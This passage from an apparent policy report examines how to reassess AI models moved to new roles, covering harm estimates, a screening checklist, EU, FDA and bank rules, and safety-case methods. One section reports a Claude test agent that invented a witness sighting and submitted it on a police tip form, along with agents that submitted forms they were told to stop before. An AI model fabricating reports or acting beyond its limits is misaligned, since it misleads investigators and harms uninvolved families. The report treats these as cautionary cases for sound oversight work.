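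Rarer disasters are even harder to include. A customer in a foreign hospital might email for approval of an emergency operation, and the model might file the message under marketing. Say the chance of a death from this is 1 in 10,000 in any month, and the insurer values the harm at 10 million units. That adds 1,000 units to the expected monthly harm, much less than ordinary misfiling. But the insurer can't learn the chance from experience, because at that rate a case would occur on average less than once every 800 years. If the real chance is 1 in 1,000, the disaster adds 10,000 units and outweighs everything else. It makes more sense to treat such outcomes separately. The approver can list those the organisation would not accept even at low odds and add a specific check for each, such as a rule that sends a person a copy of every email mentioning a hospital.

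The sum is also the same whether errors are scattered or arrive together. If the model's errors were independent, the insurer would see between about 8,800 and 9,200 missed errors almost every month. But a model's faults are systematic, so its errors can come in batches. Suppose the model sorts perfectly in 19 months out of 20, but in the twentieth a partner company changes the layout of its messages and 180,000 emails are missorted without anyone noticing. The average is still 9,000 a month. Staff could deal with 9,000 scattered mistakes as customers complained, but probably not with 180,000 at once. Errors can also be concentrated in one group of people. If most of them affect customers who write in a second language, those customers face a higher risk than the average indicates.

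Finally, the formula uses one catch rate for all errors. Reviewers may miss plausible errors more often than absurd ones, and the plausible ones may do more harm.

### A routine task on live websites

In July 2026 a Claude model submitted a false tip during a task that most people would have rated as harmless. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. This was an automated test on live websites, not a formal redeployment, but it shows how much a model can reach from a job that seems unimportant.

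On the night of July 18, the model reached a Philadelphia police website that asks the public for information about unsolved murders. It filled in the form for a real case, writing that it might have information and recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. It had made up the sighting. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) points out that the page didn't contain a description of the killer. The model left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

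Anthropic had barred the model from making purchases, logging in, creating accounts and entering personal data, and had told it not to "submit anything destructive", but had not ruled out submitting forms. A list of forbidden actions covers only what its writer thought of. Even a better list might not have been enough. In a related test, Anthropic told Claude to fill in forms and stop before the last step, but several times Claude submitted them because it expected another confirmation page. Making the model's browser unable to submit forms should have prevented both problems.

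Anthropic found the false tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, while reviewing old test records. It shut down that test the same day, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police say they heard about the false tip on October 7. Anthropic says it told them on October 8, as soon as its technical review was complete. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

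Novaknown, a small news site, also reports that Anthropic's review began in July with cybersecurity tests and reached the "lower-risk" ones last. Starting with the tests that could do the most damage is sensible, but if someone has wrongly rated a task as low-risk, that rating delays the discovery of the mistake.

The police department's systems had marked the tip as spam, and no detective saw it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and several other incidents as having had "minimal real-world impact". That is a fair description of the outcome, but it was the police department's systems that caught the tip, and nothing on Anthropic's side stopped the form from being submitted. An approver estimating the catch rate for such a task should count only checks that the organisation controls or has measured. In this case,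 the estimate would have been close to zero.

The six questions would have had mixed answers for this task. An example task does no harm on most webpages, so the typical harm per error was tiny. However, the model could reach any public form on the internet and submit it without anyone's approval, and Anthropic couldn't withdraw a form after that. The people who could be harmed most were bereaved families who had nothing to do with the test.

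*Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) also relays a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents filed another kind of sensitive form, submitting 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, which processed none of them. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal tests, which limits what a model can reach even when its instructions have gaps.

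### Whether people check less when little seems to be at stake

Most of the damage in the insurer's case came from the loss of checking, so it would help to know whether people check a model's work less carefully when they believe the work matters less. The experimental evidence is limited and only partly supports the idea that they do.

In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2025) recruited people online to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of creatures made of blocks, and analysed the results from 52 of them. They judged 40 pictures alone and then again with advice from an AI system, which was wrong about 12. Johnson told 24 participants that the disease was mild and offered a £1.50 bonus for accuracy. The other 28 read that it was life-threatening, saw a warning on the screen and could earn £4.50, though they had to be more accurate to keep it.

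When shown the AI's advice, the low-stakes group spent less time on each decision. But the high-stakes group more often gave a wrong diagnosis when the AI was wrong. The two groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy.

Extra time also seems to have helped only when the stakes were low. Johnson looked at cases where a participant had been right alone and the AI then gave wrong advice. In the low-stakes group, taking longer by one standard deviation (a measure of how much decision times vary) roughly tripled the odds that the participant kept the right answer. In the high-stakes group, the study's estimates imply that the same extra time multiplied those odds by 3.09 × 0.32, or about 1, so it made almost no difference. Johnson suggests that people who are unsure and under pressure may defer to the AI, possibly because it lets them share the responsibility.

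*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports another experiment, in which AI advice made people less willing to admit that they didn't know, which matters because an unsure reviewer should ask somebody else to look. The size of this effect did not differ significantly between high and low stakes.

These results are weak evidence about office work. Johnson's study was small, and it changed the bonus and the accuracy target as well as the description of the disease, so it can't isolate the effect of a label. Its participants also worked through 40 pictures for pay, while a clerk may look at a model's output every day for a year and get bored. The study does suggest that time spent checking is a poor measure of how well people check. An organisation could measure its catch rate by planting known errors in the model's output and counting how many its staff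 find.

The low-risk label probably does more harm through managers than through individual reviewers. The insurer decided not to pay anyone to reread a million emails because a misfiled email seemed too minor to justify it, not because anyone had become careless. That may be reasonable, but an organisation has to decide whether to keep a reviewer before it rates the role. If it rates the role as low-risk with a reviewer in place, and then removes the reviewer because of that rating, the rating no longer describes the role.

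### A short screening list

An organisation that worked through all of this for every reuse would probably waste a lot of money. Many reuses are trivial, such as having an old model tidy internal meeting notes, and the assessment could easily cost more than any harm it prevented. People may also stop filling in forms if trivial jobs require long ones.

A short screening list avoids most of this cost. Suppose a company reuses models in 200 ways a year and a full assessment takes three days. Assessing everything would take 600 working days. If screening takes 15 minutes and sends 30 of the 200 to a full assessment, the company spends about 50 hours on screening and 90 days on assessments. The list could be as short as this:

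1. Can the model send, submit, publish, delete, buy or change anything without a person approving it first?
2. Will it handle more than ten times as many cases as in its old role?
3. Did the old role have a human check that the new one lacks?
4. Could a single error, however unlikely, cause serious injury or a large loss?
5. Could an error go unnoticed for a month, or be impossible to undo?
6. Will the errors fall on people who are poorly placed to notice or challenge them, such as children, patients or people in debt?

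One "yes" is enough to require the fuller assessment, but it doesn't mean the role is dangerous. The legal risk class of the new use is a separate matter.

The meeting notes would normally pass, as long as the attendees read them and the model can't send them to anyone else. The insurer's email job fails at least the second and third questions. The task Anthropic gave Haiku 4.5 fails the first, because that question is about what the model is able to do, not what its instructions allow.

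Screening can go wrong because the person filling in the list usually wants to get on with the project, and a hurried "no" to the fourth question is hard for anyone else to check. The first three answers are easier to check because a colleague can compare them with the permission settings, the logs and the old procedure. Recording the numbers behind each answer also helps. If the record shows that the model tidies 300 sets of notes a month, someone can later notice that it is now tidying 20,000, or that another team has started using it for disciplinary hearings.

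## What the law requires when a model's use changes

Lawmakers mostly classify roles by purpose, which is a cruder test than the potential for harm used in the screening list above. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law, puts its heaviest duties on systems used for certain purposes, such as choosing whom to hire. American rules on medical devices and bank models also depend on purpose, but in different ways. A few American states regulate the developers of the largest models, but those laws hardly affect a customer who uses an old model for a new purpose.

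### Purpose and responsibility under the AI Act

Under the AI Act, a system's provider is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into use under their own name. The deployer is whoever uses it at work. Most duties fall on providers of high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it has a use listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers fields such as hiring, education and credit, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products.

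A system's "intended purpose" is the use its provider intends for it, including the context and conditions of use, as set out in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* tells readers to establish this purpose before classifying a system. A system's legal class therefore depends on how its provider documents its use, so two systems with the same parameters can belong to different classes.

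A conformity assessment checks that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose the assessment covered. So a new purpose can count as a substantial modification even if the software stays the same.

The European Commission's *Article 25*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, lists three ways in which a deployer or another third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system:

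- It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in use.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

The second rule can cover a move from one high-risk use to another, as when a company takes a system for screening job applicants and uses it to mark exams. The third covers moves into the high-risk class and expressly includes general-purpose systems. No rule on the list covers a move out of that class.

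These rules are hard to apply to an assistant that staff can ask to do anything. If a manager pastes in 40 CVs and asks for the best five, it is unclear whether the employer has changed the assistant's intended purpose or the manager has misused it. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, identifies general-purpose and agentic systems as a particular problem because their purpose can be hard to determine.

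When a company becomes the new provider, the original provider must help it. The 2026 amendments specify that this includes handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. An original provider that breaches this duty risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller firms. But the duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A vendor can do that with one sentence in its terms, and the new provider, which most needs the old test results, may then have no right to them.

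### The exemption for narrow tasks

Some systems with a use listed in Annex III are not classed as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, such a system must pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and must do at least one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, detect patterns in earlier decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepare for a later assessment. The law firm Freshfields gives sorting documents into predefined classes as an example of a narrow procedural task.

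The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as their performance at work. Ranking job applicants is profiling, so a ranking system stays high-risk even if a manager makes the final choice.

The provider judges for itself whether the exemption applies. It must write down its reasoning before the system goes into use, show this to the authorities on request, and register the system in an EU database. Recital 22 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law that amended the AI Act, keeps both duties but calls for a simpler registration form. (Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law.)

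The European Commission had until February 2, 2026 to publish guidelines on classifying AI systems as high-risk. It issued its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) for public comment on May 19. An approver can use the draft's examples as a sign of how the Commission reads the law, but the draft isn't binding.

### Postponed duties and systems already in use

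Most of these high-risk rules do not apply yet. Under the original AI Act, they would have started on August 2, 2026. The Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The postponement covers the classification rules in Article 6, the change-of-purpose rules in Article 25, and the duties that follow from them.

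Lawmakers cited the lack of technical standards as one reason for the delay. According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first harmonised standard, on quality management, only in October 2026, and the others are still in development.

The Act is more lenient toward high-risk systems that are on the market or in use before the new starting date. It applies to them only once their design changes significantly, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*, which shows the old and new wording side by side. The Act's bans on certain practices still apply, and systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design doesn't change. The grace period also covers later copies of the same type and model, as long as one unit was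 lawfully on the market or in use before the new starting date.

The law could encourage companies to keep a superseded model in a high-risk role when they might otherwise have moved it to a lower-risk one. Suppose a company starts screening applicants with an AI system in March 2027. If it never changes the design, it can keep using the system after December 2027 without taking on the high-risk duties. Replacing the model with a newer, more accurate one would probably count as a significant change in design, and the duties would then apply in full.

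The law is less clear about an old system that gets a new purpose but keeps its design. Article 111 mentions only significant changes in "designs". Recital 177 of the original Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 111* reproduces, refers to changes in "design or intended purpose". The 2026 recital on the grace period refers only to design. A company might therefore argue that a mail sorter from 2026 keeps its grace period when it starts screening applicants in 2028. The argument looks weak, because the mail sorter was not a high-risk system before the deadline and Article 25 deals with exactly this kind of change. But recitals only guide how a law is read, and a court may have to settle the point.

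### When a modified model counts as a new one

The AI Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which companies use to build many different systems. These duties, which began to apply in August 2025, include documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model needs to know whether it has taken on these duties.

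CMS's *General-purpose AI models* describes the Commission's guidance of July 18, 2025 on this question. The guidance, which is not binding, uses a threshold based on computing power, which Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) also explains. A modifier becomes the provider of a new model if

*C*<sub>mod</sub> > *C*<sub>orig</sub> / 3

where *C*<sub>orig</sub> is the amount of computation used to train the original model and *C*<sub>mod</sub> is the amount used to modify it. Suppose a developer trained a model with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The threshold is then 10<sup>25</sup>. A company that fine-tunes the model on its own letters might use 10<sup>20</sup>, which is 100,000 times too little. If the modifier can't find out the original figure, the guidance substitutes fixed thresholds. A modifier that does cross the line has to document only its modification.

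A company that redeploys a model without further training can't become the model's provider under the computation test, because it uses no computation that counts. It can still become the provider of a high-risk system, because that depends on the system's purpose. Neither test measures how much the model's behaviour has changed, and even a little fine-tuning can change it considerably.

### From screening applicants to sorting mail, and back

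Suppose a private company in Belgium licenses a system that ranks job applicants and first puts it into service in 2028, so that the grace period does not apply. The vendor later releases a version with a newer model, and the company keeps the old version to sort office mail by department.

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists employment among the fields whose duties begin in December 2027. While the system ranks applicants, the vendor is its provider and the company is its deployer. The company must follow the vendor's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants about it. These duties end when the system moves to sorting office mail, because that use is not on the Annex III list. The company doesn't need the narrow-task exemption, and no one has to report that the system has changed class.

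The vendor's documents still describe a recruitment tool. Deployers of high-risk systems must use them according to the instructions, so on a literal reading the company could breach that rule by sorting mail with the tool. It would be sensible to ask the vendor to supply the old version for general office use, with instructions that cover that use.

The amended AI Act still requires the company to take measures to develop its staff's understanding of AI, and EU data protection law still applies because letters contain personal data. If the system has kept notes on past applicants, the company would need a legal basis for using them in the mailroom, and should probably delete them.

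The mail may also include job applications. If the system only forwards them to the personnel department, it is probably either outside Annex III or performing a narrow procedural task. In the second case, its provider has to document and register it. If someone later changes its instructions, perhaps by only one line, so that it puts the promising applications on top, it is profiling applicants and is high-risk again.

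Now suppose the company starts with a system that sorts mail and decides in 2028 to rank applicants with it. Because it has changed the intended purpose, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and it is also the deployer. The main duties in each direction are as follows:

| | From screening to mail | From mail to screening |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity assessment | None | Before use, by the company itself |
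| Risk management and technical documentation | None | Required |
| Human oversight | No longer required | Required |
| Logs | No longer required | At least six months |
| Registration in the EU database | None | Required |
| Telling applicants | No longer relevant | Required |
| Reporting serious incidents | No longer required | Required |

Even if the model's parameters don't change, the company may need months of work before it can screen anyone with the model in the higher-risk role, whereas the AI Act doesn't require it to run any tests on the mail when the model moves to the lower-risk one.

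### Medical devices in the United States

Manufacturers bring most moderate-risk medical devices to the American market through a submission called a 510(k), in which they show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. Federal regulations require a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. They also require one for a major change in intended use, even if the AI model itself is unmodified.

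Some software moves brain scans with signs of stroke to the top of a radiologist's queue. If it misses a stroke, the radiologist still reads the scan, but later. If the manufacturer starts selling the same software as a way to rule out stroke, a patient whose stroke it misses might be sent home untreated. The code is the same, but the old evidence was for a use in which a radiologist still read every scan.

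The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change to an Existing Device* (2017) gives a series of questions for deciding whether a change to the software itself requires a new submission. A manufacturer usually does not need a new submission for a change that is made only to strengthen cybersecurity and has no other effect on the device, or for a change that only restores the device to its most recently cleared specification. A new submission is likely to be necessary if the change creates a risk of significant harm that the manufacturer has not effectively controlled, or if it could significantly affect clinical performance.

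Since December 2022, manufacturers have also been able to get some changes authorised in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. For example, the maker of the stroke software could retrain it on images from new scanners, provided it still detected at least the share of strokes stated in the plan. However, FDA guidance recommends that planned changes keep the device within its intended use, so a plan can help keep a model up to date but will rarely authorise a redeployment.

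Moving a model to a lower-risk role can put it outside FDA regulation. Administrative hospital software, such as an appointment scheduler, is not legally a medical device. The FDA's rules also apply mainly to manufacturers, and federal law lets doctors use a legally marketed device for a condition it was not cleared for.

### Models in American banks

Bank regulators, by contrast, have no list of high-risk uses. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies on April 17, replaced the guidance banks had followed since 2011. It warns that using a model "beyond its intended purpose" adds uncertainty and risk. A bank that extends a model's use should consider analyzing the new use and its limitations further, and review whether its existing controls are enough. Even a sound model with accurate outputs can carry high risk if the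 bank misapplies it.

This advice applies whether the new use carries more or less risk. A bank that moves a model from predicting loan defaults to forecasting branch visits, or the reverse, is using it outside its original purpose. The amount of work required depends on materiality, which combines the importance of the model's purpose with the bank's exposure to its output, such as the size of the loan portfolio. For an immaterial model, the bank may only need to keep it on a list and watch for conditions that would make it material. These could include a sharp rise in workload, as with the meeting notes.

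However, the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, and therefore most of the language models in this report's examples. A bank could apply the guidance to an old neural network that scores loans, but has to rely on its general risk management for an old chatbot. Regulators expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They can't enforce it, but they can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor model management. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, announced plans to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

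### State laws on frontier developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer must publish a report, including the model's intended uses, when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Giving an unmodified model a new use does not by itself require another report, and a customer that redeploys such a model has no duties under the law.

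The law could still affect a developer's own use of an old model. Large developers must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. If a developer used an older model on its own research systems, it might need to include the risks in such a summary.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027 and also regulate large developers. Illinois will require annual independent audits of these developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Neither law appears to require an ordinary company to reassess an unmodified model when the company puts it to a different use.

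### Whether downward moves deserve lighter rules

The AI Act demands less when a model moves to a lower-risk use than when it moves to a higher-risk one, and the FDA's rules likewise demand less when software stops being a medical device. There are good reasons for this. An applicant who misses out on a job because of a faulty ranking may never learn why and can't easily undo the harm, while someone whose letter reaches the wrong department can usually write again. If every company had to file an assessment before using an old model to sort its mail, regulators' limited staff would spend time on trivial uses and have less for hiring systems. Heavy rules might also discourage companies from taking a model out of a dangerous role.

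The argument against this begins with the fact that a use's legal class does not reflect its total harm. Annex III lists kinds of decisions, regardless of whether a company makes 100 of them or a million. The insurer's email sorting would stay outside the high-risk class no matter how many emails it handled.

When the system leaves hiring, the AI Act's duties to oversee it, keep logs and report serious incidents all lapse on the same day, just as the model starts receiving inputs it hasn't been tested on. A company that treats the lower risk classification as proof of lower risk could drop both the human checks and the records that would reveal the mistake.

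It seems right not to impose the full high-risk duties when a system moves to a lower-risk role, but hard to justify asking for nothing. The AI Act already has a lighter requirement in its narrow-task exemption, where the provider writes down why its system is not high-risk. Lawmakers could require a similar note when a system leaves the high-risk class, stating which human checks will end and how many cases the model will handle. A page would often be enough, and the company could keep it on file without submitting it. Lawmakers seem unlikely to add this duty soon, since they wrote the Omnibus largely to reduce paperwork, but an approver can still write the note voluntarily.

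## Sorting the old safety claims: which hold and which lapse

Even where no law requires it, an approver has to decide which parts of the old safety case support the new use. A safety case can contain dozens of claims, and moving the model to a new role can remove the grounds for some of them without affecting others.

One way to sort the old claims is to look for what would defeat each one. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote template safety arguments for a British defence laboratory, distinguish rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to think a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim without showing that it is false. Suppose the landlord's old model moves from repair requests to general enquiries. If it files a gas leak as routine, that rebuts the claim that it never misses one. If the old tests contained no general enquiries, that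 undercuts the claim that it sorts them well. The model may be good at the new job, but the landlord no longer has grounds for saying so. Redeployment mostly produces undercutting defeaters, which are easy to overlook because nothing has visibly gone wrong.

### Rules for reusing a part with a good record

Engineers have rules for reusing parts. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics, lets them rely on a component's service record if the component is "proven in use". It must have a restricted and clearly specified function, and the record must cover one particular configuration. The earlier conditions of use must also match the new ones closely enough. Those conditions include the functions the component performed, the systems connected to it and the people who worked with it.

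ISO 26262, the equivalent standard for cars, says how long the record must be. For the most dangerous kind of failure, the target is fewer than one incident in a billion hours. If the true rate is λ per hour, the chance of seeing no incident in *T* hours is e<sup>−λ*T*</sup>. The standard asks for 70% confidence, so this chance must be no more than 30%, which gives

*T* = 1.2 / λ

If λ is one in a billion, *T* is 1.2 billion hours without an incident. A million cars, each driven for 300 hours a year, would take four years to accumulate that.

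A language model would have trouble meeting these conditions because its function isn't restricted and its configuration includes instructions and a harness that usually change with the job. The record is also only as reliable as the organisation's logging. If the landlord's clerk corrected the model's mistakes every afternoon without writing them down, two years of service show little about how often the model was wrong.

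Carmakers buy some parts that were designed without a specific car in mind. ISO 26262 calls such a part a "safety element out of context". Its maker writes down what it assumed about the car, and the carmaker checks each assumption. A sensor's maker might assume that another unit will reject impossible readings. If the car has no such unit, the carmaker has to add one or show that the sensor is safe without it. Similarly, the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know what customers will do with it. But developers tend to publish test results, and customers often have to work out the assumptions behind them.

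Code is easier to reuse than its verification evidence. *A Method to Generate Reusable Safety Case Argument-Fragments from Compositional Safety Analysis* (Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues, 2016) cites estimates that this evidence costs more than $100 per line of code, and up to $1,000 where failure would be most serious. To make more of this evidence reusable, the paper's method attaches two kinds of contract to a component. A strong contract ⟨*A*, *G*⟩ lists assumptions *A* that must be true in every use of the component, and guarantees *G* that then always apply. A weak contract ⟨*B*, *H*⟩ adds guarantees *H* that apply only where the further assumptions *B* are also true.

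The landlord could write his old claims in this form. The strong contract might assume that a message is short enough for the model to read whole, and guarantee that the model returns one of two labels. The weak contract might assume that the message is a repair request in English, and guarantee that the model misses no more than 2% of urgent ones. When the model moves to general enquiries, the weak assumption *B* is false, so the weak guarantee *H* lapses, but the strong guarantee *G* still applies. *B* is hard to list completely because nobody knows every feature of a message that affects a language model, so such a contract is weaker evidence for a model than for a sensor.

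Aviation has a practical version of the same idea. Under 2004 guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, the maker of a reusable software component states, for each certification objective, whether the component earns full, partial or no credit, and what the aircraft's builder still has to do. An approver can use this scheme without adopting the rest of aviation's paperwork.

### Ariane 5

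A well-known failure of a reused assumption destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket on June 4, 1996, about 40 seconds after its main engine ignited. An inquiry board chaired by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions traced the loss to the unit that measured the rocket's position and motion. The unit's software came from Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

One part of the program converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't be larger than 32,767. Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause an error during conversion, and they protected four. They left the other three unprotected to save processing time, reasoning that their values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. That was true for Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster, and the number became too large. The backup unit failed first, and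 the main unit, which ran the same software, failed a fraction of a second later. The main unit then sent out diagnostic data, which the flight computer treated as real flight data, and the computer swung the engine nozzles hard over.

The calculation aligned the unit before launch and was not needed in flight. It kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because of a requirement from Ariane 4. The engineers had not tested the unit with Ariane 5's trajectory.

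Ariane 5 was a move to a harder role, so it isn't direct evidence against moves to easier ones. If the software had moved from the faster rocket to the slower one, the number would have stayed in range. But a role that is easier overall can still be harder in the one respect that matters. A model that moves from answering customers to tidying meeting notes has a less important job, but a three-hour transcript is much longer than any customer's question, and the old evidence may not cover inputs of that length.

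### The York method, stage by stage

Safety researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS, a method for building safety cases for machine-learning components. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a program that finds stop signs in pictures from a self-driving car's camera. Suppose a council later puts the same program on a refuse lorry to list damaged signs. The method has six stages, and the move affects each differently.

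1. **Scope.** Engineers describe the component's job, its surroundings and the hazards. In the car, the program must detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it, because the car has to have room to stop. On the lorry, a missed sign leaves a gap in a list, so the council needs new requirements.
2. **Requirements.** The engineers turn these needs into measurable targets. The car's program must score at least 0.90 on a measure that combines missed, false and misplaced detections, and must keep that score in rain, fog and glare and when signs are damaged. The council cares most about damage, and may care very little about fog.
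3. **Data.** They check that the data are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. The labels on the old pictures are as accurate as before, but the pictures are less relevant if the lorry's camera points at the kerb.
4. **Learning.** They record how they trained the model and why they chose it over other candidates. This record is still true, although the best compromise between missed and false detections may be different for the council.
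5. **Verification.** They test the model on difficult cases that its developers haven't used. The results carry over for conditions that the lorry will also meet.
6. **Deployment.** They list their assumptions about the hardware and inputs, then test the program in place. A cheaper computer may need a compressed copy of the model, which stores each parameter less precisely and can be less accurate. The council would then have a slightly different model under the same name.

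Moving the model therefore leaves the fourth stage almost unchanged, but most of the first must be reexamined. A company that only reran its old tests, at the fifth stage, would miss changes in what the tests are for.

Paterson and colleagues designed the method mainly for traditional machine learning, not large language models, and someone who buys access to a language model can rarely complete the third and fourth stages. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic hasn't disclosed the parameter count, architecture, training data or methods of Claude Opus 5. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by separating the argument about a general-purpose model from the argument about the system that uses it. The developer can supply much of the argument about the model, but the organisation that redeploys the model has to rewrite the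 argument about the system, covering both the system's defined operating context and what happens outside it.

### Transfer assurance

A full safety case is expensive to repeat. *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023), also from the York researchers, proposes a three-stage process for repeating only part of one.

During initial development, engineers build the model and its safety case, then search the case for conditions whose change would invalidate it. They build a monitor for each condition. For example, if a speech recogniser was trained on adult voices, a monitor should detect when a child is speaking.

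The second stage begins when a monitor raises an alarm or a developer wants to change the model. People who understand the safety case then assess how much the change affects it and record their reasoning. They may find that the model can stay as it is if they restrict its use. Otherwise, they plan retraining that leaves as much of the safety case as possible intact.

In the third stage, engineers retrain the model, repeat the affected parts of AMLAS and update the monitors. The hope is that they won't have to repeat all the work on layers that stay frozen.

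Picardi and colleagues wrote this for models that change while doing the same job. In redeployment, the job changes and the model stays the same, so the third stage mostly doesn't apply, but the first two are still useful. The move itself is reason enough for an approver to review the assumptions, without waiting for a monitor to raise an alarm.

In one of their examples, a classifier is right 87% of the time, and the safety case assumes that it meets a certain kind of object once every 10 hours, so it makes a mistake about once every 77 hours (10 ÷ 0.13). If it moves to a place where it meets the object every 2 hours, it makes a mistake about every 15 hours. Its accuracy hasn't changed, but a simple counter would show that the safety case no longer applies.

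Picardi and colleagues say there is no guidance yet on when to gather new data, when to relabel old data and when to restrict the model's use. They also have no strategy for assuring part of a retrained model. An approver who keeps half of an old safety case is therefore relying on judgement rather than an established method.

### Accuracy

An accuracy claim depends on the inputs, what counts as a right answer, and when the model has to answer. A change in any of these can invalidate the claim, even if the model keeps the same task.

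The Epic sepsis model is a well-known hospital example. Epic, a large American supplier of medical-records software, developed it with data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The AUC was 0.63. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays. At an alert threshold in Epic's recommended range, the model would have raised an alert in 6,971 stays, or 18%. Only 843 of those, about one in eight, were sepsis cases. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67% of them. In 183 of the cases it found, doctors had not given antibiotics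 in time, so the alert might have helped.

Some of the gap reflects differences in how the Michigan researchers and Epic defined and timed sepsis, not differences in the patients. Epic objected at the time that hospitals were supposed to tune the model before using it. That is a reasonable defence, but it implies that the original figure didn't carry over without tuning.

In October 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled its sepsis model and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, then tested how the original version's accuracy varied with the timing of its predictions. Its AUC was 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole stay, but 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for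 sepsis. When they counted only predictions made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, the model did about as well as chance. It may have been detecting doctors' suspicions from their orders.

This was a small statistical model, and a current language model would fail in other ways, but the general problem is the same. If a model's accuracy in its old role depended on clues that staff left in the records, it won't have those clues in a role where no one has looked at the case yet.

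### Fairness

Fairness claims usually compare groups, so they can lapse when the mix of cases changes in only one group. They also depend on which measure of fairness the testers used.

Suppose a council uses a model to flag forms for a second look. It flags 80% of the forms that contain a mistake and 10% of those that don't, whether the applicant is young or old. In its first job, 10% of the forms from each group contain mistakes, so 47% of flags are correct for both groups. In its second job, 10% of young applicants' forms contain mistakes, but 30% of old applicants' do, so 47% of flags are correct for the young and 77% for the old. The claim that the model flags correct forms at the same rate for both groups still holds, but its flags are no longer equally likely to be correct for both.

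An old fairness test also doesn't show how a model treats groups the test didn't include. A model that screened graduates, for example, may never have processed a form from someone over 60.

### Refusals and actions

The trained tendency to refuse harmful requests carries over with the model's parameters. How strongly it shows depends on the instructions, and new jailbreaks can make a safety claim false even if it was true when it was tested. The new role may also change which requests are harmful. For example, a model can give a tenant's address to the landlord's staff, but it should not give it to a stranger who writes in through the website.

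Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, contains an example of a safety claim that depends on instructions. Anthropic found that the model had become worse in some ways at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm. It largely fixed this by changing the standing instructions in its own chat service, and said it was working on a fix in the training of later models. A company that uses the model for a helpline doesn't automatically get those instructions, so the good behaviour in Anthropic's chat service may not carry over.

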